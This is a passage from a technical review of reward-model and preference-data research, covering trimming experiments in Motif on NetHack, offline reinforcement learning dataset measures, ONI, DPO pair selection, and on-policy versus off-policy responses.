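The agents' performance dropped only slightly with 25 per cent of the data trimmed from each end or with a cap of 700, but it collapsed with 35 per cent trimmed from each end or with a cap of 400.

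### Fewer pairs as well as a narrower range

A pair remains after trimming only if both of its observations do. Each observation remains with probability 1 − 2η, so with random pairing, a fraction (1 − 2η)² of the pairs remains.

| Trimmed from each end | Observations kept | Pairs kept | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 500,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 405,000 |
| 15% | 70% | 49% | 245,000 |
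| 25% | 50% | 25% | 125,000 |
| 35% | 30% | 9% | 45,000 |

This agrees with the sizes Klissarov and colleagues report, about 100,000 pairs at 25 per cent and a few tens of thousands at 35 per cent. The collapse therefore came when the dataset lost nearly two thirds of its remaining pairs. A neural network may fail with 45,000 comparisons even if they cover the full range of play.

They report similar sizes for the caps of 700 and 400, and we can reverse the same arithmetic to estimate how much of the data each cap kept. If 100,000 of the 500,000 pairs survived the cap of 700, the share of observations that survived is the square root of a fifth, so the cap kept roughly the lowest 45 per cent of the data. If 30,000 pairs survived the cap of 400, it kept roughly the lowest quarter.

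| Cut | Part of the score distribution kept | Pairs kept | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each end | 25th to 75th percentile | about 125,000 | slight drop |
| Cap of 700 | lowest 45% (estimate) | about 100,000 | slight drop |
| 35% from each end | 35th to 65th percentile | about 45,000 | collapse |
| Cap of 400 | lowest 25% (estimate) | a few tens of thousands | collapse |

The table is fairly strong evidence that the best score wasn't the limit in this experiment. Agents did much better with the cap of 700 than with 35 per cent trimmed from each end, even though the cap left no episodes above about the 45th percentile and the trimming left episodes up to the 65th. More than half of the recorded observations came from episodes that scored over 700, and agents trained with *Motif*'s reward outscored the recorded agents, sometimes by a factor of two. The agents trained under the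 cap therefore probably scored well above anything their reward model had seen, as people who hold the ordering view would expect.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of a narrow range from that of a small dataset. In both procedures, the number of pairs is 500,000 times the square of the share of observations kept, so keeping less of the distribution also means keeping fewer pairs. Both successful cuts kept about half of the distribution and at least 100,000 pairs, while both failures kept less than a third and far fewer pairs.

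The training schedule may have made the problem worse. Klissarov and colleagues trained the reward model on 80 per cent of the pairs for ten passes, by which point the error on the other 20 per cent had stabilised. Counting repeats, the model saw four million pairs with the full dataset, but it would have seen only 360,000 with a dataset of 45,000 pairs if the number of passes stayed the same after the cuts. In that case, it may have failed partly because it hadn't finished training.

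### Why the agents may have been hard to disturb

The small losses under moderate cuts are also weak evidence that those cuts did little harm, because the agents in this test received the game's own reward as well as the learned one. An agent with both can partly make up for a worse reward model by following the game's score. In the main experiments, the learned reward alone produced higher scores than the game's reward alone, and combining them produced higher scores still. Training on the learned reward alone would have shown more clearly how much each cut hurt.

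Trimming episodes by score may also leave the reward model's inputs nearly unchanged. In *Motif*, the reward model scores each short message separately, without the rest of the episode as context. Two of its highest-scoring messages, "The door opens." and "You kill the newt!", are as likely to appear in an episode that scores 300 points as in one that scores 3,000. Good players must pass through the early levels too, so their episodes contain most of the messages in the bad episodes, plus some others. A return cap therefore removes only the messages found exclusively in good play.

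T-REX gets its labels from the ranking of whole recordings, so removing the best recordings removes everything labelled as best. In *Motif*, by contrast, Llama can label a message from a terrible episode as excellent. The cap of 700 therefore lowers the highest episode return in the data, but it may hardly lower the quality of the best event in the reward model's training data.

The labels also added knowledge that wasn't in the recordings. Llama 2 had learned about NetHack from its training text, and it preferred a message mentioning a staircase because stairs lead deeper into the dungeon. It could do this even if the recorded agent ignored the stairs and died a moment later. Comparisons between labellers support this explanation: when Klissarov and colleagues kept the same 500,000 pairs and changed only the size of the language model that labelled them, the larger models' labels led to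 more successful agents on a task that required reaching the third dungeon level. Human judges who know a task well would also add such knowledge, but the result may not carry over to tasks where judges can recognise good behaviour only after seeing examples of it.

The program also limited the harm that errors in the learned reward could do. It set all rewards below the median to zero, and it divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. The second appearance therefore earned an eighth of the reward, and however often an agent repeated a message, the total was at most about 1.2 times the first reward. In the two-room grid of McKinney and colleagues, by contrast, an agent could stand on an overrated cell and collect its reward indefinitely.

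When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by counts, agents got stuck in loops even with the full dataset, repeatedly trying to use objects that the game's controls didn't let them use. The tolerance to cuts therefore depends partly on how they trained the agents, and other systems that maximise a learned reward directly may tolerate much less.

### Separating the number of pairs from their range

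A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. It needs two datasets besides the full one and the one trimmed at 35 per cent.

| Dataset | Range of episode scores | Pairs | If the number of pairs matters | If the range matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | all | 500,000 | works | works |
| Random sample of the full dataset | all | 45,000 | fails | works |
| Trimmed at 35% | middle 30% | 45,000 | fails | fails |
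| Trimmed at 35%, with new pairs added | middle 30% | 500,000 | works | fails |

The random sample is easy to test because its pairs already have labels. The last dataset is also feasible, because trimming at 35 per cent leaves about three million of the ten million observations, more than enough for 500,000 pairs. However, a language model would have to label about 455,000 new pairs. If both causes contribute, the two added datasets should give intermediate results.

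The same approach could show which part of the range matters. Training on only the lowest, middle or highest 30 per cent of observations would leave 45,000 of the original pairs in each case. If a lack of top examples limits the reward model, the model fitted to the highest group should do best. If correct ordering is enough, the model fitted to the lowest group should do nearly as well. The model fitted to the highest group might also do worst, since McKinney and colleagues found that data concentrated on good behaviour can produce a reward model that trains a new agent poorly.

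For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give each reward model the same number of training updates and train the agents on the learned reward alone. They could also test every reward model on the same held-out pairs from the uncut data, to see whether cutting the data had made its rankings worse. They could add a cut by message instead of by episode, deleting every pair that contains one of the messages the full reward model ranks highest. That would lower the highest message score in the reward model's training data, which the return cap may not have done.

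### Quality and coverage in offline reinforcement learning

Klissarov and colleagues linked their test to research on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from fixed recordings without letting it try anything new. The recordings contain actions and true rewards, so there is no reward model. How well the policy performs depends on what the recordings contain, and researchers have developed measures to describe their contents.

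Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defined two such measures. Trajectory quality is the average return of the dataset, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found by ordinary training scores 1:

TQ = (average return of the dataset − average return of a random policy) / (average return of the best policy − average return of a random policy).

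State-action coverage counts the distinct combinations of situation and action in the dataset and divides by the number in a reference dataset of the same size:

SACo = distinct state-action pairs in the dataset / distinct state-action pairs in the reference.

The reference was the complete record of an agent's training. If a random policy averages 10 points, the best policy 90 and the dataset 50, trajectory quality is 0.5. If the dataset contains 30,000 distinct combinations and the reference 60,000, coverage is also 0.5.

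Trajectory quality and state-action coverage differ from spread and ceiling. One dataset type is 80 per cent random play and 20 per cent expert play. Its trajectory quality is low because most of the play is bad, but its best trajectories are as good as the expert's. Average quality therefore can't show whether top examples are missing. State-action coverage ignores returns and counts each state-action pair once, however often it occurs.

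Schweighofer and colleagues made 150 datasets in six simple environments, using random, expert, mixed and noisy play as well as complete training records. They trained nine algorithms on each dataset five times, 6,750 runs in all. Within each environment, or group of similar environments, every dataset had the same number of steps, so dataset size couldn't explain differences in the results.

The results depended on the algorithm. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, did well only when trajectory quality was high. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action and may choose actions the recordings rarely contain, needed high coverage. Algorithms that keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour did well if either measure was high or both were moderate. Complete training records balanced the two well and worked for most algorithms. The *Motif* recordings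 are of this kind, which may be one reason they were still useful after so much was removed.

Other work on offline learning mostly agrees that coverage matters but is less clear about quality. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) argues that a policy can beat the recorded one only if the data include "bad" exploratory actions that the recorded policy would not have taken. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports that DQN needed some coverage even when the data were rich in reward, while a more pessimistic algorithm learned from good trajectories without it. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large populations of interacting agents, coverage correlated strongly with performance. Quality was a weaker predictor, except when the data were purely expert or purely random.

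*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) suggests when data quality might stop mattering. It trains policies to schedule jobs on machines and finds that the result depends more on coverage than on the quality of the recorded schedules. It attributes this to a reward that matches the final objective exactly and arrives throughout the task, and to recordings that all have the same length. Under these conditions, a random schedule gives accurate information about each decision in it. T-REX succeeded under a similar condition, where each small improvement counted for about the same at every level of play.

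### Size as a rival explanation

*The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2022), the other study that Klissarov and colleagues cite for their design, supports the suspicion that the amount of data matters. Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues let agents explore simulated control tasks without a goal, then added rewards for each task and trained policies offline on this data. The number of recorded steps predicted a policy's performance considerably better than the average, total or 80th-percentile reward did.

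The study's datasets ranged from 2,000 to five million steps, a factor of 2,500, so size could have a large effect. The *Motif* cuts reduced the data by a factor of only about 11. The loss of data is therefore a plausible explanation for the collapse in *Motif*, but we can't infer from the study how much of the collapse it accounts for.

The largest datasets all had five million steps, so comparing them shows the differences that remain when size is equal. The table gives the returns of policies trained on three kinds of recordings. The best policies on these tasks score a little under 1,000.

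| Task | Random actions | Best exploration without a goal | Agent trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 978 | 986 |
| Same task, harder start and rarer reward | 0 | 965 | 975 |
| Make a two-legged robot walk | 147 | 456 | 980 |

In the first task, random movement caught the ball often enough to teach a policy nearly everything it needed. In the second, random movement never succeeded, so even five million steps of it were useless. An agent that looked for unfamiliar situations, however, collected the necessary data without knowing the goal. For walking, even the best exploration without a goal missed most of what a good policy has to do. A large dataset therefore can't make up for kinds of behaviour that are missing from it.

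*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) also used data collected by exploring without a reward. Ordinary algorithms trained on those data matched or beat algorithms designed for offline learning, so part of the difficulty that the offline algorithms address comes from narrow data.

These thresholds may not apply to reward models. An offline policy has to learn from the recordings both which outcomes are good and which actions lead to them. The *Motif* agent needed the recordings only for the reward, because it could learn by playing which actions led to which messages. A reward model probably needs less coverage than an offline policy, as long as the comparisons include the events that the agent will encounter.

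### Labelling messages while the agent trains

Later work on *Motif* removed the fixed recordings. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) built ONI, in which a language model labels messages from the agent's own play during training. They tried three kinds of reward. The ranking version compares pairs of messages, as *Motif* does. The classification version trains a network to predict whether the language model would label a single message as helpful. The retrieval version uses no network; it looks up stored labels and gives no reward for a message without one.

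ONI's classification version matched *Motif* on every task but one, where it still did well. It needed neither the billion steps of play that *Motif* requires beforehand nor the game score used to train the agents that produced them. Early in training, ONI's labels covered only the messages a beginner would see, but this didn't limit the agent as a return cap might, because the data improved as the agent played better.

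Zheng and colleagues ran a test close to the random sample proposed above. They kept a random 10 per cent of the labels, and then a random 1 per cent. The retrieval version did much worse at 1 per cent, but the classification version did about as well as before. A full run on the faster hardware produces about 810,000 labels, so 1 per cent is about 8,000. In another test, running the language model on more hardware produced many more labels but did not significantly change performance. They suggest that many of the labels are redundant.

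If a network can learn a useful reward from ONI's 8,000 labelled messages, dataset size becomes a less convincing explanation for the collapse in *Motif*, which used 45,000 pairs, and the narrow range becomes a more likely one. Size can't be ruled out, though, because the two tests aren't equivalent. A label of "helpful" or "unhelpful" places a message on a fixed scale, while a comparison gives only its position relative to one other message. ONI's classifier also never labels the same message twice, so its 8,000 labels cover 8,000 different messages, while the random pairs in *Motif* contain many repeats.

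A further test shows that variety can be harmful if it changes how often the reward model sees common events. When Zheng and colleagues ran the ranking version with every copy of each message, the agent learned well, but it failed to learn when they kept only one copy of each and the list levelled off at about 70,000 messages. They suspect that removing duplicates left too few comparisons involving common messages, especially the blank message that NetHack shows when nothing notable happens.

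The coverage coefficient explains why this could happen. With one copy of each message, the blank one makes up 1 in 70,000 of the data. If it makes up a tenth of what the agent encounters, the ratio w is 7,000, and this message alone contributes 7,000² / 70,000, or 700, to the average of w². The factor by which the policy can magnify the reward model's error is therefore at least √700, or about 26. The lists with and without duplicates contain the same number of distinct messages, but the one without duplicates covers the agent's experience far less well.

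*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested *Motif*'s approach without the division by counts. The researchers showed pairs of message sequences to the language model and instructed it to disfavour repetition. The agents did about as well as those with the count-based reward when the model gave its preferences during training, but performance collapsed when the researchers collected the preferences beforehand. The researchers suspect that the policy changed too often for a fixed set of preferences to remain useful. This is another reason to doubt that a dataset trimmed by 25 per cent would have been adequate without the count division.

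### Cutting the lower tail of a language model's responses

Developers often build preference data for a language model by sampling several of its responses to a prompt, scoring them with an existing reward model, and pairing the best with the worst. Sampling more responses pushes both members of the pair further into the tails. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200. For most of the models, results fluctuated or got worse as the number of samples grew.

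To find out which tail was responsible, they drew 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean score μ and standard deviation σ. They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each with one kind of pair and one pair per prompt, and trained all four models on each dataset. The position of the pair changed while the number of pairs stayed the same, which avoids the main weakness of the *Motif* test.

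The best results usually came from preferring the response at μ + 2σ to the one at μ − 2σ. On the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, this gave the instruction-following Llama model a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points higher than with the usual pairs of best and worst responses. Preferring the response at μ + 2σ to the one at μ + σ gave only 34.6 per cent.

Of the two extremes, only the lower one made results worse. With the rejected response fixed at μ − 2σ, results improved as the preferred response got better, which gives some support to the ceiling view. Replacing that rejected response with the worst one lowered performance. Pairs of the best and worst responses also had the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to them.

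Another explanation is that DPO's updates, like a reward model's, shrink as the model gives the right choice a higher probability. If one response is excellent and the other is obviously broken, that probability soon reaches, say, 0.99, and the pair then has about a fiftieth of the effect of a pair at 0.5. The model has learned to avoid broken responses, which it rarely produced anyway, and learns little more from that prompt.

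Xiao and colleagues applied the result by sampling n responses and preferring the best, while taking the worst of only five as the rejected response. Increasing n raised performance, at least up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. If scores are normally distributed, however, the worst of five lies on average at μ − 1.16σ and falls below μ − 2σ only about 11 per cent of the time. The worst of 200 lies on average at μ − 2.75σ. The method's success suggests that the exact position of the rejected response matters less than keeping it away from the extreme.

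These tails differ in kind from those in *Motif*. Xiao and colleagues cut the tails of each prompt's responses, using a learned score, and trained with DPO, which fits no separate reward model. An extreme score may also reflect an error in the scoring model as much as the quality of the response. However, their recipe gave similar results with a second scoring model, and their findings held with 400 samples per prompt. No model got worse after training on any of the 21 kinds of pair.

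### Selecting pairs by the size of the gap

Xiao and colleagues got their worst results from pairs with small gaps, so an obvious alternative is to keep only pairs whose scores are far apart. This has almost the opposite effect to trimming the tails. Suppose the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Trimming 25 per cent of responses from each end keeps a quarter of all random pairs. Keeping only pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 also keeps a quarter, but essentially none of the same ones, because two responses between 0.25 and 0.75 can't be more than 0.5 apart.

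| Selection | Pairs kept | Average gap | Responses most often included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.33 | all equally |
| Both scores between 0.25 and 0.75 | 25% | 0.17 | the middle half |
| Gap of at least 0.5 | 25% | 0.67 | the best and worst |

Labels are more reliable when the gap in reward between the two responses is larger. If the whole scale spans 6 units of reward in the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap after trimming is 1 unit, and a judge prefers the better response 73 per cent of the time. When pairs are instead selected for a large gap, the average is 4 units, and the judge prefers the better response 98 per cent of the time. Trimming the tails of returns can therefore make the labels noisier as well as narrow the data. This probably didn't happen in *Motif*, where the episode's score didn't determine how far apart two messages were.

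Selecting for large gaps removes noisy labels, but it also removes the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues found most useful, those between two of the best responses. In this example, no two responses from the best quarter can be more than 0.25 apart, so the selection removes every direct comparison between them. The reward model still gets some information about their order from comparisons with poor responses. But when nearly every judge prefers both to the same poor response, the labels hardly show which of the two is better.

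Developers can keep some of the close pairs by checking whether scoring models agree on the order, instead of requiring a large gap between the scores. Suppose two scoring models each order close pairs correctly 70 per cent of the time and make independent errors. They would agree on 58 per cent of the pairs and be right about 84 per cent of the time when they agree. Scoring models trained on similar data share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller. The filter also discards the other 42 per cent of the close pairs, so researchers would have to compare it with a random selection of the same size to tell whether it helps by improving the labels.

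## Whose responses should be compared: a mixed pool, stronger models or the policy itself

Developers must also choose which language models write the responses that judges compare. A mixed pool of weak and strong models gives the data a wide spread. A few of the strongest available models raise the best score in the data. The policy's own responses may be neither varied nor especially good, but they best cover what the reward model will have to score, at least when training starts.

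People who hold the coverage view would therefore compare the policy's own responses, and those who hold the ceiling view would compare responses from strong models. On the ordering view, who writes the responses matters little as long as judges rank them correctly. Most of the relevant experiments use DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Removing the weak or the strong models from a pool

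Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of pools in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses to the UltraFeedback prompts with 30 open models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a program chose two of the 30 responses, and a language model judge rated both.

The selection method in this test, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), used an ensemble of small networks to predict a score for every response and estimate how uncertain that score was. DRTS draws random scores that reflect these predictions and their uncertainty, then pairs the response that scores highest in one draw with the response that scores lowest in another. It therefore tends to pair a very good response with a very bad one, while the randomness keeps the choices varied.

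The researchers repeated this with three smaller pools. They used DPO to train the 8B starting model of the Tülu 3 recipe on each set of pairs. The table shows how much the model's scores rose on four benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Pool | Mean | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
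|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 | +0.240 | +0.129 | +0.019 | +0.060 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 | +0.059 | −0.003 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 | +0.105 | +0.100 | +0.036 | +0.050 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 | +0.152 | +0.114 | +0.025 | +0.070 |

Dropping the 15 smallest models removed 85 per cent of the mean gain, although all the strongest models remained in the pool. Dropping the 15 largest, which probably lowered the best score, removed only 35 per cent. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the mean gain had a standard deviation of only 0.006 when the researchers repeated the selection five times with all 30 models.

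The strongest models mainly helped on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the gain was about 0.07 with both the full pool and the ten-model pool, 0.062 with the 15 smallest models and 0.002 with the 15 largest. The ten-model pool needs a third as many responses as the full pool, though its five largest models probably account for much of the computation.

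The 15 smallest models have up to 23 billion parameters, so the best responses in that pool were probably still better than the student's. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that improving the preferred responses beyond the student's level adds little.

The poor result for the largest models may be partly specific to DPO, the only algorithm with which Melikidze and colleagues tested the four pools. With the full pool, they also tried double Thompson sampling (DTS), which picks two responses predicted to be among the best, similar to the pairs that a pool of strong models would supply. The mean gain was only 0.023 with DPO, but 0.128 with IPO and 0.103 with SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. But MaxMinLCB, another method that pairs strong responses, produced almost no gain with any of the three algorithms.

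### Reward models fitted to pairs from the full pool

Melikidze and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry reward models to pairs from the full pool, but not to the smaller pools. They chose the pairs in different ways, started each reward model from the same Tülu model, and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2. In the table, the ratings are the judge's average scores out of 5, and the gains are relative to the starting model.

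| How the pairs were chosen | Preferred rating | Rejected rating | Mean gain with DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two responses expected to be among the best (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Two responses whose order is most uncertain (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Highest-rated over lowest-rated | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
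| Probably good and probably bad (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains with DPO depend on the gap in quality. The three methods with gaps above 1.5 points gained more than 0.1, and the other three gained less than 0.05.

The reward models don't follow this pattern. InfoMax mostly chose small, older models, whose erratic quality is hard to predict. Its preferred responses had the lowest rating in the table, but its pairs produced a reward model at least as good as random pairs did. DTS chose the best pairs on average but produced a worse reward model. These results count against the ceiling view. However, that view predicts that excellent examples help most in telling excellent responses from good ones, while RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick a correct response from among wrong ones.

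It is less clear whether choosing pairs with a large gap improves a reward model. DRTS gained 0.312 in the main comparison but averaged only 0.277 over the five repeat runs, about the same as random selection. It did better than random selection on two of three other prompt collections and slightly worse on the third.

Reward models also needed more data than DPO. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their quality gap beat 60,000 random pairs, while a reward model needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match one fitted to the full dataset without active selection. Random selection gave good results, so Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the quality gap for reward models.

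### Recognising the writer instead of the quality

The Qwen pairs gave the best average result with DPO but by far the worst reward model. It scored 0.390 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.568 for random pairs and 0.25 for guessing. On the other three collections of prompts, the Qwen pairs also gave only a small gain over guessing, between 0.085 and 0.153. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model scores to a lack of diversity, since the same two models wrote every pair.

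A more specific explanation is that the reward model learned to recognise which model wrote a response. The 32B model wrote every preferred response, so any habit that distinguishes its writing from the 0.6B model's, such as a typical opening or layout, predicts the label perfectly. The reward model could fit the data without learning anything about quality. Recognising these habits would hardly help on RewardBench 2, which has responses from 20 models and some written by people, so the two Qwen models' habits rarely identify the correct answer.

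DPO can still benefit from such pairs. If the student becomes more like the 32B model and less like the 0.6B model, its answers will usually improve, whichever features it learned from the pairs. The weak-model pairs of Geng and colleagues had the same structure and may have worked partly for this reason.

In a mixed pool, which model wrote a response is still a cue, but a weaker one, because most models win some comparisons and lose others. Suppose model A's responses beat model B's 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that scored responses only by which model wrote them would put all of A's responses ln 4, or about 1.39, above all of B's and order 80 per cent of these pairs correctly. During reinforcement learning, however, every response comes from the policy, so this reward model would either give all of them nearly the same score or reward the policy for sounding like A.

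In the 30-model experiment, the judge, Qwen 3 235B, also wrote some of the responses. If it preferred its own style, the reward model would learn that preference from the labels.

The reward model fitted to the Qwen pairs is only suggestive evidence, because Melikidze and colleagues didn't check which features it had learned. Researchers could test this by comparing its accuracy on pairs of responses from different writers with its accuracy on pairs from the same writer. If it relied on the writer's identity, it would do well when the writers differed but little better than chance when they were the same.

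### Adding a stronger model's responses to the policy's own

Zhang and colleagues also suspected that a reward model had learned superficial features. In addition to their rubrics, they fitted ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, to pairs of responses to medical prompts. The on-policy pairs came from the policy itself, Qwen3-8B-Base, and the off-policy pairs came from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained the policy with each reward model by reinforcement learning.

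| Pairs used to fit the reward model | Policy's win rate (%) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 26.8 | 0.3036 |
| Off-policy | 22.4 | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7 | 0.3032 |

Training the reward model on Gemini's excellent responses alone produced a worse policy than training it on the policy's own mediocre ones, as we would expect from Razin and colleagues' results. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 off-policy responses to the same number of on-policy ones, the win rate rose by 3.9 points but the HealthBench score stayed the same. GPT-4.1 had both labelled the pairs and judged the win rate. They therefore infer that the reward model learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly, and that the added responses did not improve the policy's medical ability.

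Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so these features can't simply be signs of which model wrote a response, because that couldn't predict the label. If the inference is right, the reward model must have learned superficial differences among Gemini's own responses, or among the policy's.

Pairing two responses from the same model means that no comparison links the two models' responses, so the reward model can place Gemini's responses relative to the policy's only through the features they share. Comparing one response from each model would link them, but the reward model could then learn to score responses by which model wrote them, since Gemini's would nearly always win.

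The experiment is too small to show that off-policy additions don't work in general. The combined dataset was twice as large as the others, so the higher win rate may come from the amount of data. With 1,000 test prompts, a difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could also explain part of the observed difference. Ten passes through so few pairs may also have caused overfitting.

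Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have trained Bradley–Terry models successfully on off-policy responses, with up to 20 million samples, and cite the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of reward models. Twenty million is 4,000 times the 5,000 samples they added themselves. In the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranks first with 84.1 per cent. The earlier Skywork-Reward model built on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size scores 73.1 per cent.

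The two versions may differ in more than the amount of data, but a reward model trained on enough varied data can clearly judge responses from many different writers. Zhang and colleagues point out that collections this large are hard to find in specialised fields such as medicine.

### When the policy's own responses work better

Three studies compared on-policy and off-policy responses while keeping the training method the same. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models for two rounds and tried every order of the two sources. *SimpleMix* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) broke the results down by task. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took its off-policy responses from a single strong model.

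The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO on responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. The source labelled "UltraFeedback" refers to the dataset's original responses, which came from models ranging from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. The studies used different scoring models to label the pairs, so the fairest comparisons are within a row.

| Model trained | Study | Outside source | Before (%) | Outside responses (%) | Own responses (%) |
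|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Sun and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, before preference training | Sun and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B starting model | Li and Khashabi | UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Li and Khashabi | UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Sun and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
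| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Wang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

The two weakest models did better with outside responses, and most of the stronger ones did better with their own. Wang and colleagues also found that outside responses worked much better for a version of Mistral 7B that had received little training after pretraining.

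Part of the explanation is the quality of the two sources. Sun and colleagues took responses from the policy and from UltraFeedback to the same prompts and had a preference model choose between them. Before training, Llama 3's responses won 62 per cent of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40 per cent and Phi-2's 23 per cent. The researchers' rule is to use the policy's own responses if they win more than half. (The paper's formula gives the opposite share, but its figures make sense only this way round.)

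They applied the rule to five models, each at three points: before training, after a round of training on outside responses and after a round on the model's own. It picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases, although in four of these the difference was less than one point. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. With a different training method, SLiC-HF, the rule also missed a serious failure, in which Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent when a round on its own responses followed a round on outside ones.

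The most useful kind of training data for Zephyr changed during training. After one round on UltraFeedback responses, a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0 points, while a round on Zephyr's own responses added 12.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and then good responses to refine what it has learned.

To separate the effects of variety and quality, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct. These were off-policy too, but better and less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second round, after UltraFeedback, they added 8.6, compared with 3.0. Variety therefore seems to have helped more at first and quality more later. But two responses from a mixed pool probably also differ more in quality than two from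 one model, and that difference alone may explain UltraFeedback's early advantage.

How closely the responses resemble the policy's writing also matters. Wang and colleagues measured this from the probability that the policy gives to each word or part of a word, adjusted so that its own responses score close to 1. Qwen's responses scored 0.60 with Llama 3 as the policy and 0.54 with Gemma 2. A reward model rated Qwen's responses above both policies' own, but both policies performed slightly worse when trained on them than when trained on their own.

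How much is lost by using outside responses depends on their source. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the policy's own responses were 6.3 points better than UltraFeedback's in one study, but only 1.2 points better than Qwen's in the other. The studies differ in other ways too, but the gap is probably smaller partly because Qwen's responses are better. A strong model isn't always a good source, though. For Gemma 2, responses from Llama 3.3 70B worked about as well as Qwen's, while those from Athene, another 70B model, gave a win rate of only 57.2 per cent.

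### Combining the policy's responses with others

Wang and colleagues tried to get the quality of a strong model without its unfamiliar style. In their method, Qwen writes only the first two to eight tokens of each response and the policy writes the rest. In one example, the policy refused a request for a specific event, but it described one in detail when Qwen supplied the opening "A few years ago".

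These short openings raised the average reward of Gemma's responses most of the way to Qwen's, while the measure of resemblance fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. The win rate rose from 68.4 to 71.9 per cent for Gemma and from 48.1 to 50.6 per cent for Llama 3. The responses kept improving as the openings grew to about 50 tokens, but the trained policy did best when Qwen wrote ten or fewer. The researchers tuned the training settings for the new method but used recommended ones for on-policy training, so the comparison may slightly favour the new method.

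A simpler approach is to mix the two kinds of data. Li and Khashabi used half on-policy and half off-policy data and kept the total number of pairs the same. The win rates were 29.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 20.6 per cent for the Tülu model, both higher than with either source alone. Equal shares worked better than the other proportions they tried.

A model's own responses and outside responses may complement each other because they help with different tasks. For Llama 3.1, training on its own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in programming than training on outside responses. The win rate was 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower in personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that longer answers didn't explain these differences.

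Comparing a policy's correct and incorrect solutions reveals the mistakes it actually makes, which may be why its own responses work well in mathematics. In creative writing, many different answers can be good, and other models may supply kinds the policy rarely produces. The benchmark has only 805 prompts in total, though, so the small differences on open-ended tasks could be due to chance.

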